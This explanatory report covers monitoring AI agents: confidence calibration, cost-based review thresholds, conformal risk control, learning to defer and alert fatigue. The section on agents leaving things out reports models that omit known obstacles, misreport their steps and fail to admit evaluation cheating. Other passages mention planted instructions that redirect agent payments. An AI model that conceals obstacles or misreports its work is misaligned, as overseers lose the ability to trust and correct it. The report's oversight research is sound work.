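Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the whole task. On 300 questions that required looking up several facts, Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. Averaging over all steps partly hides these errors because they cancel. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly (72% compared with 66%), but it was overconfident at every step and its calibration error was about twice Qwen's.

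They then gave two smaller models up to 50 steps to complete chores in a simulated household. In the last ten steps, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were 42 points too high and Llama-3.1-8B's were 83 points too high. The number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agents' stated forecasts did, because failing runs lasted longer. The step count reached an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the forecasts. Llama's 0.29 is worse than chance, which means it tended to be more confident in runs that failed. Correcting Llama's forecasts against results brought the calibration error almost to zero, but only by giving nearly every step the same forecast.

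The result depends on the task. On the look-up questions, Gemini's runs were so short that the step count carried almost no information, and its stated confidence ranked the runs better. The 50-step runs used models far weaker than the best now available, so the size of their errors may not apply to newer ones. A firm should test a confidence score on its own agent and its own work, and compare it with a simple measure such as elapsed steps.

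Training can make an agent's confidence scores more reliable. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded when its forecasts matched the outcome of the task. On the same household benchmark, its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without any loss in performance. It could recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail, but was less able to tell which of several attempts at the same task would go wrong. A purchasing agent with this skill could warn the supervisor that one supplier would be difficult, but might still not notice when the negotiation went wrong.

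### From one step to the whole task

A task can have a low chance of success even when each of its steps scores well. Suppose that a negotiation with one supplier takes 40 steps, each 99% reliable, and that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. The chance that all 40 succeed is 0.99^40, or about 67%. Raising it to 95% would require each step to be almost 99.9% reliable.

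Small errors in the scores grow in the same way. If an agent scores each of 40 steps at 99.5% when the true figure is 99%, multiplying the scores gives 82% instead of 67%. Lin and colleagues found this in chains of four questions, where calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 on single answers grew to 0.36 to 0.53 for the whole chain.

Errors in real work are often linked. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

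p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. When ρ is zero, only the product remains. When ρ is positive, the steps tend to succeed or fail together, and the product is too low.

In the 40-step negotiation, a 99% chance of getting each step right means the chance of a run without errors could be anywhere from 60% to 99%, depending on how errors are spread across runs. It would be 99% if the only source of error were a 1% chance that the agent misread the unit of measure at the start and then got every step wrong. It would be 60% if no two errors ever fell in the same run, because the 1% chance of error at each of the 40 steps would then spoil 40% of runs.

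Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B's errors clustered in certain household runs. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gives an expected 49% of runs still free of errors, but the actual share was 62%. After 50 steps, the expected share was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

When errors are linked, a run is more likely to finish without any, but a run that does go wrong tends to contain more of them. An agent that misreads a unit at one step of a negotiation may get every step wrong, and may carry the error into the other 19 negotiations if it uses the same figure there. Multiplying the step probabilities gives the correct chance of an error-free run only if each one is the chance that a step succeeds *given that every earlier step did*, and a supervisor rarely has those numbers.

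An error at one step doesn't always ruin the task, since an agent can go back and repair it. In the household runs, the agents stated about 85% confidence in the action that first set them back. They recovered the lost progress in about 60% of the runs with such a setback, but completed the task in only 10% of them with Qwen and 8% with Llama.

Knowing for certain that an agent will fail isn't enough to decide whether to interrupt it, because some failures are easy to fix. Lin and colleagues argue that the useful measure is how much better or worse the expected result would be if someone stepped in than if the agent carried on, and that the cut-off depends on the downsides of each choice.

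### Confidence drawn from past decisions

Instead of asking the model for a confidence score, a firm can look at how often experts have overturned similar answers. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, using the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Each time a patient's drugs changed, GPT-5-mini had to decide whether a new line of therapy, or stage of treatment, had begun. Clinicians had already made all these decisions for an earlier study, so the researchers could simulate a review and check the results.

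The method, evidence-calibrated selection, groups similar decisions and counts what the experts did. To apply it to contracts, suppose lawyers have ruled on ten clauses of one kind and counted three as change-of-control clauses. The method adds one to the three and two to the ten, so that a handful of cases can't produce certainty, and gets a rate of 4 in 12, or one third. If the agent then passes another such clause as harmless, the starting estimate is a one-third chance that a lawyer would overrule it. The method gives this estimate the weight of four cases and combines it with the agent's record on such clauses. If the agent had passed six of the ten as harmless and the lawyers had overruled it once, the chance of error is (1 + 4 × ⅓) ÷ (6 + 4), or about 23%, and the confidence score is about 77%. As rulings accumulate, the starting estimate counts for less relative to the agent's record.

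The method multiplies the scores of all the decisions about a patient, treating the decisions as independent. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest products, and their rulings update the scores and go back to the model as examples. The goal was that only 5% of all patients would have at least one wrong decision and no review.

| How patients were chosen for review | Share reviewed to reach 5% remaining error |
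|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest self-reported confidence | 62.2% |
| Evidence-calibrated selection | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of the errors | 29.8% |

Evidence-calibrated selection needed 28% less review than selection by the model's self-reported confidence and 46% less than random selection. The self-reported scores were weak because they hardly varied. The model gave 96% of its decisions at least 8 out of 10, so the product of the scores for each patient mostly reflected the number of decisions. The calibration error was 0.278 for self-reported confidence and 0.058 for the evidence-calibrated scores.

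Counting the errors by type of decision also revealed a pattern. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63% of the decisions but 5% of the errors. Changes involving a transplant made up 9% of the decisions but 34% of the errors, because the right answer depended on the doctor's reason for the transplant, which the records often left out.

In practice, a clinic would have to review more than 44.6% of patients. The true error reached 5% at that point, but a clinic that didn't already know the answers couldn't tell. It would have to continue until the method's own estimate of the error reached 5%, which happened after 56% of patients. That is still fewer than the 84% needed when the estimate was based on self-reported confidence. The study also covers only one disease, one small model and 136 patients, and the method provides little information about kinds of decision that experts have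 rarely seen.

### Choosing between acting, asking and refusing

Many screening systems label a step either safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues argue that this mixes up a harmful action, which the system should block, with an acceptable one that needs the user's permission. Their model, Safety Sentry, chooses whether to execute the step, ask a person or refuse. It receives the task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and any notes about the user's preferences.

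The model computes the probabilities of executing, asking and refusing. If refusing is at least as likely as each of the other two, it refuses. Otherwise it divides the probability of executing by the combined probability of executing and asking, and compares the result with a threshold. For example, if the probabilities are 55% for executing, 35% for asking and 10% for refusing, the result is 55 ÷ 90, or 61%. With a threshold of 68%, the model asks. A firm can make the model more cautious by raising the threshold, but no threshold setting can override a refusal.

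Chen and colleagues trained Safety Sentry, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on steps that agents had taken in real office software, such as a ticketing system and a password manager, and on examples from public safety tests. Two language models labelled each step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked all the test labels. On 1,436 test steps, Safety Sentry made the right choice 91.0% of the time. It asked needlessly on 5.05% of the steps it should have executed and executed 4.96% of those it should have asked about. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate of the general models they tried, was right 72.7% of the time, with corresponding error rates of 13.5% and 14.8%. The general models were not trained on these labels, so some of the gap may be because Safety Sentry learned the labellers' particular standards.

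Safety Sentry's accuracy fell to 85.4% on an email service it had not been trained on. Its rate of needless questions rose to 16.5% and its rate of missed questions to 7.7%. Claude Opus 4.7 had a lower rate of needless questions on that service, 11.5%, but missed 20.5% of necessary questions.

About a third of the test steps called for a question, far more than a supervisor would expect in ordinary work. The purchasing agent's 980 harmless steps a week would produce about 49 needless questions at the rate from the familiar software, and about 160 at the rate from the email service.

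Chen and colleagues tested steps where a note about the user's preferences changed the right answer, such as a note that a cautious user wanted to confirm every permanent change. Safety Sentry was right on 87.0% of these steps with the note, while Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 72.5% without the note to 56.5% with it. The manufacturer could use such a note to require approval for all two-year commitments, but an attacker who can edit the note gains another way to attack the system.

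### When the agent leaves something out

A confidence score can't alert a supervisor to a problem that the agent leaves out of its report. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes Astra for complex professional work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has a section titled "Blocker Deception", compares both models with the earlier GPT-6 Astra and describes them as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", in a passage quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Better calibration would not help, because the agent has met the obstacle and left it out.

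OpenAI had already held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly for a similar fault. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026), the model was less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had taken. Asking a model directly doesn't reliably reveal what it did. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, reported in Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026), models that had broken the rules admitted it and said it was wrong less than half the time when asked.

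Suppose the contract-reading agent can't open a scanned annex that contains a change-of-control clause. It lists the clauses it found elsewhere, with well-calibrated scores, and doesn't mention the annex. The list looks complete to the lawyer, who has no low score to investigate. A negotiating agent could leave out a supplier's condition in the same way.

The software around the agent can catch this without relying on a model's judgement. It carries out every request to open a file, so it can record each failure. A fixed rule can then compare the list of files supplied with the list of files that opened and produced readable text, and alert the lawyer to every file missing from the second list.

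## Setting the threshold between missed warnings and false alarms

The most direct way to choose a threshold is to compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent.

### When a review pays

Let p be the chance that a step is harmful, L the loss if the harm goes ahead, c the cost of a review and d the share of harmful steps that a reviewer catches. If nobody reviews the step, the expected loss is pL. If somebody does, the principal pays c for certain, and still loses L if the step is harmful and the reviewer misses it, which has a chance of p(1 − d). Review is the cheaper option when

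c + p(1 − d)L < pL.

Subtracting p(1 − d)L from both sides leaves c < pdL, so a review pays when

p > c/(dL).

Suppose a bad offer costs the manufacturer €10,000, a review costs €20 in time and delay, and the buyer who reviews offers catches 90% of the bad ones. Reviewing a bad offer then saves €9,000 on average, so a review is worthwhile when the chance that the offer is bad exceeds 20 ÷ 9,000, or about 0.22%. The system should therefore raise an alert whenever its confidence that the offer is sound drops below 99.78%. If the buyer catches only half of the bad offers, the threshold rises to 20 ÷ 5,000, or 0.4%. A buyer who misses more bad offers should be asked to review fewer steps, because each €20 review prevents less loss on average.

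Some versions of the rule count the burden of a review only when the alert turns out to be false. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), on sorting computer-security alerts, treats a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 10), or 9.1%. Counting the burden of every review would give 10%. The two versions give almost the same threshold when a miss is hundreds of times as bad as a false alarm.

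A threshold of 0.22% requires scores that are accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that, with a perfect reviewer, the confidence threshold that minimizes expected cost is 1 − c/L, and that any constant bias in the scores adds to that cost. If the purchasing agent overstates its confidence by one percentage point, an offer it scores at 99.8% has a 1.2% chance of being bad. The system lets that offer through, although the risk is more than five times the threshold. The coding agents described earlier were overconfident by tens of percentage points.

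A score that ranks errors better doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions about what to review. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) studied a model that predicts whether a stretch of the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon on a given day. They counted a missed warm day as equivalent to 100 reviews and a false alarm as equivalent to three. With a perfect reviewer, a check is therefore worthwhile when the chance of error is above 1% for a day predicted safe, or above 33.3% for a day predicted warm. A separate model trained to estimate the chance of error ranked errors slightly better than the original model's confidence did (AUROC 0.889 compared with 0.869). Yet using it led to a loss equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day, compared with 0.416 for the plain confidence rule. It had to estimate risks close to 1% from only 1,195 examples,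 and it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. The weights are illustrative, but a firm with a few hundred checked negotiations would face the same shortage of data.

### Why one threshold can't serve every field

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a related condition for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Let q be the chance that the software has read a field correctly, and r the chance that the field is wrong after a person has reviewed it. Accepting the field costs (1 − q)L on average and reviewing it costs c + rL, so review pays when

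q < 1 − r − c/L.

If the only errors left after review are ones the reviewer missed, r equals (1 − d)(1 − q), and the condition reduces to the first rule, p > c/(dL). But r can also include correct values that the reviewer changed to wrong ones, which the first rule does not account for.

The right-hand side depends on L, and the fields of one document can differ enormously in what an error costs. Suppose that each review costs €2 and leaves 0.5% of fields wrong:

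| Field on an invoice | Loss if wrong | Review pays when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's bank account | €20,000 | 99.49% |
| Total payable | €500 | 99.1% |
| Delivery note number | €10 | 79.5% |
| Description of an item | €2 | Never |

If every field had the same threshold, setting it at 99% would have the reviewer spend the day checking delivery notes and descriptions, while setting it at 80% would let through a bank account number with a one-in-six chance of being wrong. The effort a review takes and the errors reviewers miss also vary by field, since a person can check a total by adding up the lines but may have nothing to check an account number against.

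Review can even make results worse. If the software reads 99.8% of account numbers correctly, sending them to a person who leaves 0.5% wrong raises the error rate from 0.2% to 0.5% and costs €2 each time. Yu and colleagues show that reviewing a group of cases raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. On their river data, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time. Lonkar's argument is purely mathematical, so a firm has to get L and r from its own records, but few firms record how often their reviewers are wrong.

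### When harm is rare

Suppose the purchasing agent sends 1,000 messages and ten of them are harmful. The firm tries two thresholds on the chance of harm, p, where a lower threshold means more alerts:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 108 | 16 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 9 | 6 |
| Missed warnings | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 99 | 10 |
| Precision | 8% | 38% |

The low threshold wrongly flags one harmless message in ten, and the high threshold about one in a hundred. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even a rate of one in a hundred produces 10,000 false alarms for every million harmless actions.

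Even with a precision of only 8%, the low threshold can be the better choice. Moving to it from the high threshold adds 92 alerts, three of which are about harmful messages. At €20 each, the extra reviews cost €1,840. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful messages would prevent 2.7 more losses on average, so the low threshold is cheaper when each loss exceeds about €680. If a harmful message could commit the manufacturer to the wrong quantity of brackets, the low threshold is worth its 99 false alarms. If the worst it could do is waste €300 on a sample in the wrong size, the high threshold is better, even with four misses.

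The cost rule gives the same answer if p is the share of harmful messages among the *extra* alerts, which is 3 in 92, or 3.3%. The overall precision of 8% is too high to use for p because it includes the six harmful messages that the high threshold would have flagged anyway.

This comparison keeps d at 90% for both thresholds, but alert fatigue from the low threshold's longer queue can reduce it. If d fell to 50% at the low threshold, that threshold would stop 4.5 harmful messages on average, compared with 5.4 at the high threshold.

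### Choosing by miss rate, workload or fixed rule

Many firms can't put a credible figure on L when it includes, for example, the cost of offending a supplier they have used for 20 years. They can start instead from something they do know.

A firm can set the highest miss rate it will tolerate, such as 5% of harmful steps, and accept however many alerts that takes. Lawyers who search documents for litigation set recall targets in a similar way. This approach suits harm that is serious but hard to value in money. However, a strict target can require the firm to flag nearly everything. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model score the risk of 125 actions by coding agents, many of them ambiguous or disguised. Catching every dangerous action required a threshold so low that almost every safe action also raised an alert. Turan deliberately chose hard cases, so ordinary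 work should be easier, but a firm should check how many alerts a miss rate would produce before committing to it.

A second option is to base the threshold on how many alerts the team can handle. If the buyer can read 30 alerts a week and the agent takes 1,000 steps in that time, the threshold is set at the level that would have flagged the riskiest 3% of past steps. *LEASH* (2026) sets thresholds this way for agents that operate a computer, although it hands the flagged tasks to a stronger agent instead of a person. The method uses only the order of the scores, so it works even when they are badly calibrated.

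Yu and colleagues prove that when losses differ, a limited number of reviews should go to the cases with the largest expected saving, pdL − c. With d at 90% and c at €20, reviewing a step with a 1% chance of losing €50,000 saves an expected €430, while reviewing one with a 10% chance of losing €200 loses an expected €2. The steps most likely to go wrong are therefore not always the ones most worth reviewing. Reviewing should stop once the expected saving falls to zero, even if the buyer has time left. Each further review saves less than the one before, which gives a firm a way to judge whether a second reviewer would be worth the salary.

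Yu and colleagues' proof doesn't account for a live supervisor seeing steps one at a time. The buyer can't pick the week's 30 best cases on Monday, because most of the steps haven't happened yet. The threshold has to be based on earlier weeks, and an unusual week will produce far more or fewer than 30 alerts. If a supplier starts planting instructions in its quotations, the firm needs more reviews that week, but a strict quota would drop any alerts beyond the 30th.

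The third option is to combine the score with hard rules. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a rule with three conditions, any one of which is enough to escalate:

escalate if confidence < threshold **or** the action is irreversible **or** its cost > the agent's limit.

Under this rule, the system raises an alert about an irreversible action even when its confidence is high. The cost rule supports this. Suppose a duplicate order would leave the manufacturer with €220,000 of surplus brackets. If a review costs €20 and the reviewer catches 90% of errors, the threshold for an alert is an error risk of about 0.01%, or one in 10,000. No confidence score now in use can reliably distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one of one in 2,000, so the firm may as well review every binding offer. The threshold is much higher for cheap and reversible steps, so a rough score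 is good enough for them.

The purchasing agent can't unsend any email, so "irreversible" should cover only messages that commit the manufacturer to something. The cost limit should apply to the total value of open offers rather than to each offer.

### Conformal risk control

A firm that sets a target miss rate needs some assurance that its threshold will meet the target on new work. If 5% of the harmful steps in a test sample went undetected, the true rate might be higher. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method for choosing the threshold with a small safety margin, so that the miss rate meets the target on average. The method applies to any loss that is bounded and never increases as the system becomes more cautious.

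For missed warnings, the method works as follows. The firm collects n steps that it knows to be harmful, along with the risk score that the system gave each one. For any threshold, it counts the number m that would have passed without an alert. It then chooses the highest threshold for which

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the tolerable miss rate. With 99 harmful steps and a limit of 10%, the threshold may miss nine of them, because (9 + 1) ÷ 100 is exactly 10%. The added 1 treats the next, unseen step as if it were already a miss.

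The method works because the next harmful step, if it comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when they are all ranked by score. The system misses it only if it lands in one of the lowest ten, so the chance of a miss is 10%. This doesn't depend on how good or well calibrated the scores are. Bad scores still meet the limit, but they cause many more false alarms.

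The guarantee holds only on average, though. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, specifies that the average is over both the new case and the sample used to set the threshold, but a firm draws only one sample. If that sample has 99 harmful steps and the limit is 10%, the threshold's true miss rate typically differs from 10% by about three points in either direction, so one firm may end up with 7% and another with 13%.

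The sample size also restricts how low a limit a firm can set. Since m can't go below zero, α can't go below 1/(n + 1). A 5% limit needs at least 19 harmful steps and a 1% limit needs 99. If one step in 100 is harmful, finding 99 of them by random sampling means labelling about 9,900 steps. Taking them from past alerts would be much quicker but would invalidate the guarantee, because the sample would leave out the kinds of harm the system tends to miss.

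A system can also stay within an overall error limit while failing where errors matter most. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) studied planted instructions that change one field of an agent's action, such as the recipient of a payment. About 12% of the fields in their tests named a target, so a 1% limit across all fields could allow errors in about 8% of target fields if all the errors fell there. In one benchmark, a system with a 10% overall limit had an overall error rate of only 2.9% but let through every attacked target field. Rahman and colleagues fixed this problem for targets by setting a separate threshold for each type of field. They could not set a 1% limit for passwords and other credentials, because a calibration sample contained at most 22 examples.

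The main assumption is that old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. A new supplier, a new type of contract or a seasonal change in prices can violate this assumption. An attacker violates it deliberately by looking for messages that score as harmless. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds that any trained model behind the scores must stay fixed, so the guarantee no longer holds when the vendor updates the agent.

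Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested what happens when the work changes, using a version of the method that limits the share of errors among the answers a model gives without help. With thresholds set on one dataset, the share of errors exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers to another dataset on which the model's ordinary error rate was above the limit. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not fix this. A monitor given the correct answer to every question avoided false guarantees by certifying none of the 16 transfers, but a firm with those answers would have little need for a threshold.

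Kotte also gives a way to check whether an error limit is realistic. If a model's error rate is μ and the firm wants an error rate of at most α among the cases people don't review, people must review at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of all cases, even if the confidence scores rank every error perfectly. A contract-reading agent that was wrong on 24% of clauses would have to hand over at least 15.6% of them to meet a 10% limit. With real scores, the share would be higher.

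### Learning to defer

Learning to defer trains a system to compare the agent's chance of being right with the supervisor's, whereas a threshold on the agent's confidence considers only the agent. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier together with a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the expert should answer. The training data contain each case, its correct answer and the expert's answer. The best possible rejector passes a case to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right.

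Suppose the contract-reading agent is 70% sure about a badly drafted clause in Hungarian, and the buyer's lawyer, who reads no Hungarian, would be right 55% of the time. With an ordinary threshold of 90%, the clause goes to the lawyer. A system that had learned when to defer would leave it with the agent, which is more likely to be right, though the firm would do better to find a lawyer who reads Hungarian. Now suppose the agent is 92% sure about a clause that the lawyer negotiated in person and will certainly read correctly. The learned system would send this clause to the lawyer, even though the agent's confidence is above the threshold.

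Mozannar and Sontag prove that their training method is consistent. With no restriction on what the model can learn, the method's ideal solution makes the same choices as the best possible classifier and rejector. This guarantee holds in the limit of unlimited training data and does not cover a model trained on a few hundred examples. It also gives no bound on misses like the one from conformal risk control. In its basic form, the method weights all errors equally and ignores the cost of the expert's time, although Mozannar and Sontag show how to add costs.

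*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for assigning fraud alerts to analysts at financial firms. The system estimates each analyst's chance of being right on each case, then assigns the cases as a batch to minimise the cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload limit. It needs only one analyst's answer for each past case, whereas earlier methods for teams needed every analyst's answer. The cost of errors was 8.4% lower on average than with the alternatives tested. However, the nine analysts were simulated, so the result depends on how well the simulation copied human mistakes.

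Most of these systems also assume that an expert is equally reliable throughout the day. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) instead give the rejector the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers. This beat the standard method on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, in tests with simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time. The record can include only cases that the system sent to the expert and that someone has since checked. In a takeover, it may take years to find out whether the lawyer read a clause correctly.

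Most firms lack the data to use learning to defer at the start. A manufacturer with one buyer and a new purchasing agent has no history of the buyer's decisions to learn from. The manufacturer can begin with the cost rule and a few hard rules, and keep the records it would need for a better method later.

### Tuning the threshold in practice

The first step is to run the alert system silently. It scores every step the agent takes and records where it would have raised an alert, without showing the alerts to anyone. Hospitals test diagnostic AI this way. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends a silent run to measure how often alerts would occur, how quickly they would arrive and how much data is missing. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that a silent run can't directly show whether the tool reduces anyone's workload, because nobody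 has used it yet. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes silent evaluation as a useful stage that researchers still carry out inconsistently, so there is no agreed procedure to copy.

Silent runs with agents raise two further problems. Harmful steps go ahead during the run, so the manufacturer should have a person approve every binding offer until it ends, or replay old negotiations instead. A real alert would also have changed what came next. If it had led the buyer to correct a misread unit at step five, the 30 alerts logged after it would not have occurred. Counting the first alert in each negotiation separately gives a fairer idea of the workload.

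Next, people label a sample of steps as harmful or fine without seeing the scores, and they will disagree. Turan had a language model label the 125 coding actions in the role of three different reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers may differ less or more, but a firm should have two people label some of the same steps and settle what counts as harmful before it discusses percentages.

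The sample must include steps below the alert threshold, because recall, the share of harmful steps the system catches, can't be estimated from flagged steps alone. Suppose ten weeks of silent running produce 10,000 steps, and a trial threshold flags 500 of them. The buyer labels all 500 and finds 60 harmful ones, so precision is 12%. The buyer then labels a random 475 of the 9,500 unflagged steps, or one in 20, and finds two harmful ones. Scaling up by 20 gives an estimate of 40 missed warnings, so the system catches about 60 of 100 harmful steps.

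That estimate is very rough, because finding two harmful steps in 475 could mean anything from about five missed warnings to more than 140. Recall could therefore be anywhere between 30% and a little over 90%. Even finding none wouldn't prove that the system misses nothing. Lonkar gives the 95% upper limit on the error rate after n independent checks without an error as 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The limit is about 3% after 100 clean checks, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995 checks. Steps from the same negotiation tend to share errors, so the number actually needed is higher.

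The buyer can learn more from the same amount of labelling by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be common, and weighting the results to match the true number of steps in each band. The sample should still include some of the steps that looked safest, because an agent that is confidently wrong makes its worst errors there.

A firm that labels only its alerts will gradually miss more harmful messages. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, ten of them harmful, suppose the buyer complains about the 99 false alarms after a month of the low threshold, and the firm switches to the high one. Precision rises from 8% to 38%, and every figure on the dashboard improves. Missed warnings also rise from one to four, but no one looks at the messages that raised no alert. The firm would see no reason in its alert records not to raise the threshold again, and it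 may not discover the damage until the wrong brackets arrive.

Banks that monitor payments for money laundering test thresholds above and below the current setting. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Rule Definition and Pre-Implementation Testing* suggests that institutions with many transactions try "above-the-line and below-the-line testing", raising and lowering the thresholds in a test environment and comparing the output. The guidance presents this mainly as a way to reduce false alarms, but a bank could also find suspicious payments it has been missing among the extra cases that appear when it lowers the threshold.

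Once the messages are labelled, the firm chooses the cut-off based on cost, miss rate or workload. Lonkar recommends choosing it on one part of the labelled data and then testing it once on an unused part. If the system fails, loosening the limit until it passes defeats the purpose of the test. Each supplier's messages should all go in the same part, since otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of messages that the firm used to choose the cut-off.

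After the alerts go live, the firm should keep labelling a small random sample of steps that raised no alert, and repeat the whole exercise when the work or the model changes. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Automated Transaction Monitoring* calls for a review at least once a year. That is too infrequent for agents, whose underlying models may change several times a year.

A new model can shift the threshold even if no one changes a setting, particularly if the agent itself decides when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be, and measured the accuracy at which each model became as likely to act as to escalate. Neither size nor design predicted this threshold. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano, from the same company, and 56% and 81% for two models in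 the Qwen3.5 family.

Stating the costs explicitly helped some models. When a wrong answer cost four times as much as a review, the right policy was to escalate whenever accuracy was below 75%. GPT-5-mini's rate of following this policy rose from 64.7% of cases to 87.1% when the researchers stated the costs and let it reason for longer. Newer models may do better, but a firm that switches models should assume the old cut-off no longer applies until it has run the new model silently on the same work.

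## Alert fatigue: what it is and how strong the evidence is

Alert fatigue is a decline in attention to alerts as they become more numerous, repetitive or useless. A supervisor who never read alerts carefully has a different problem, because their attention hasn't declined. The cost rule for setting a threshold uses a fixed value for d, the share of harmful steps that a reviewer catches, but in practice d may fall as alerts multiply.

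Researchers have seldom measured that decline. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of computer alerts for doctors. Only one review measured alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as the measure. The reviews mostly report how many alerts appeared and what share doctors accepted or overrode (dismissed and went ahead anyway). None of these figures shows whether attention has changed. Ray and colleagues propose looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other causes. Dismissing a useless alert counts as an appropriate response.

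### Other reasons for missing a warning

A buyer who approves a bad offer from the purchasing agent may be suffering from alert fatigue, but there are other explanations:

| Cause | What happens | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue | The buyer reads the week's first alerts and clicks through the later ones | The buyer catches fewer harmful offers as alerts accumulate |
| Automation bias | The buyer assumes that the agent's offer is right | The buyer misses errors even when alerts are few, but finds them after working out a price independently |
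| Poor detection of rare events | The buyer has seen no harmful offer for six months and overlooks one | The buyer catches a larger share when harmful offers are common |
| Reasonable dismissal | The buyer skips a kind of alert that has never been useful | An expert who checks the skipped alerts agrees with nearly all the dismissals |

Reasonable dismissal is the hardest to tell from fatigue, because both produce a long record of ignored alerts. Ray and colleagues suggest comparing how often people dismiss different kinds of alert. If the rates are similar for every kind, fatigue is a likely cause. If they differ widely, people may be judging each kind separately, though they can still judge badly.

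Supervisors can miss faults for several reasons at once. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. It cites research linking long use of automation to reduced vigilance and loss of skill, so a supervisor could get worse at spotting rare faults without receiving many alerts. It is a position paper and reports no new measurements.

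Fatigue and automation bias are especially hard to tell apart when a supervisor responds to approval prompts. A doctor who dismisses a drug alert is keeping their own prescription, so trusting the computer more would mean dismissing fewer alerts. But a supervisor who approves an agent's step is accepting the agent's work, so fatigue and overtrust both lead to clicking "approve" and look the same in the firm's records. The difference matters because sending fewer prompts should help a tired supervisor but may do nothing for an overtrusting one.

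### Responding to alerts and relying on silence

Psychologists distinguish compliance, the tendency to act on an alert, from reliance, the tendency to carry on with other work when there is no alert. In the purchasing agent's week of 1,000 steps, about one alert in four flagged a bad step, and about one in 234 steps without an alert was bad.

In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because they make alerts less believable. Missed warnings should reduce only reliance, since the buyer has less reason to trust silence and goes back to reading the outbox.

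Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who tracked a target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no help, and a second had a spoken alert that was always right. The third group's alert caught all of these failures but added 32 false alarms, and the fourth group's alert missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

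The missed warnings had the effect the theory predicts. Students whose system missed some failures responded to every alert they got and found 95% of the failures it missed, but their tracking suffered because they had to keep checking the gauge. False alarms hurt performance in more ways. Students whose system gave false alarms could safely have ignored the gauge while the alert was silent, because it never missed a failure. They checked the gauge anyway, and they tracked worse during silent periods than the group with the perfect alert. They were also worse at telling real failures from normal readings than the students who had no alert system.

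Even so, they responded to 93% of the real alerts, compared with 96% in the group with the perfect alert, and wrongly went along with 35% of the false ones. More than half of their alerts were real (40 of 72), far more than the one in four in the purchasing example. The experiment was also too short to show the effect of months of false alarms.

Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2014), in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, found a similar asymmetry. False alarms affected both how people responded to alerts and how much they trusted the system when it gave no alert, while missed warnings didn't affect how they responded to alerts. This pattern appeared in people's decisions and response times but not in their reported confidence, so asking supervisors whether they still trust the system may not reveal these effects.

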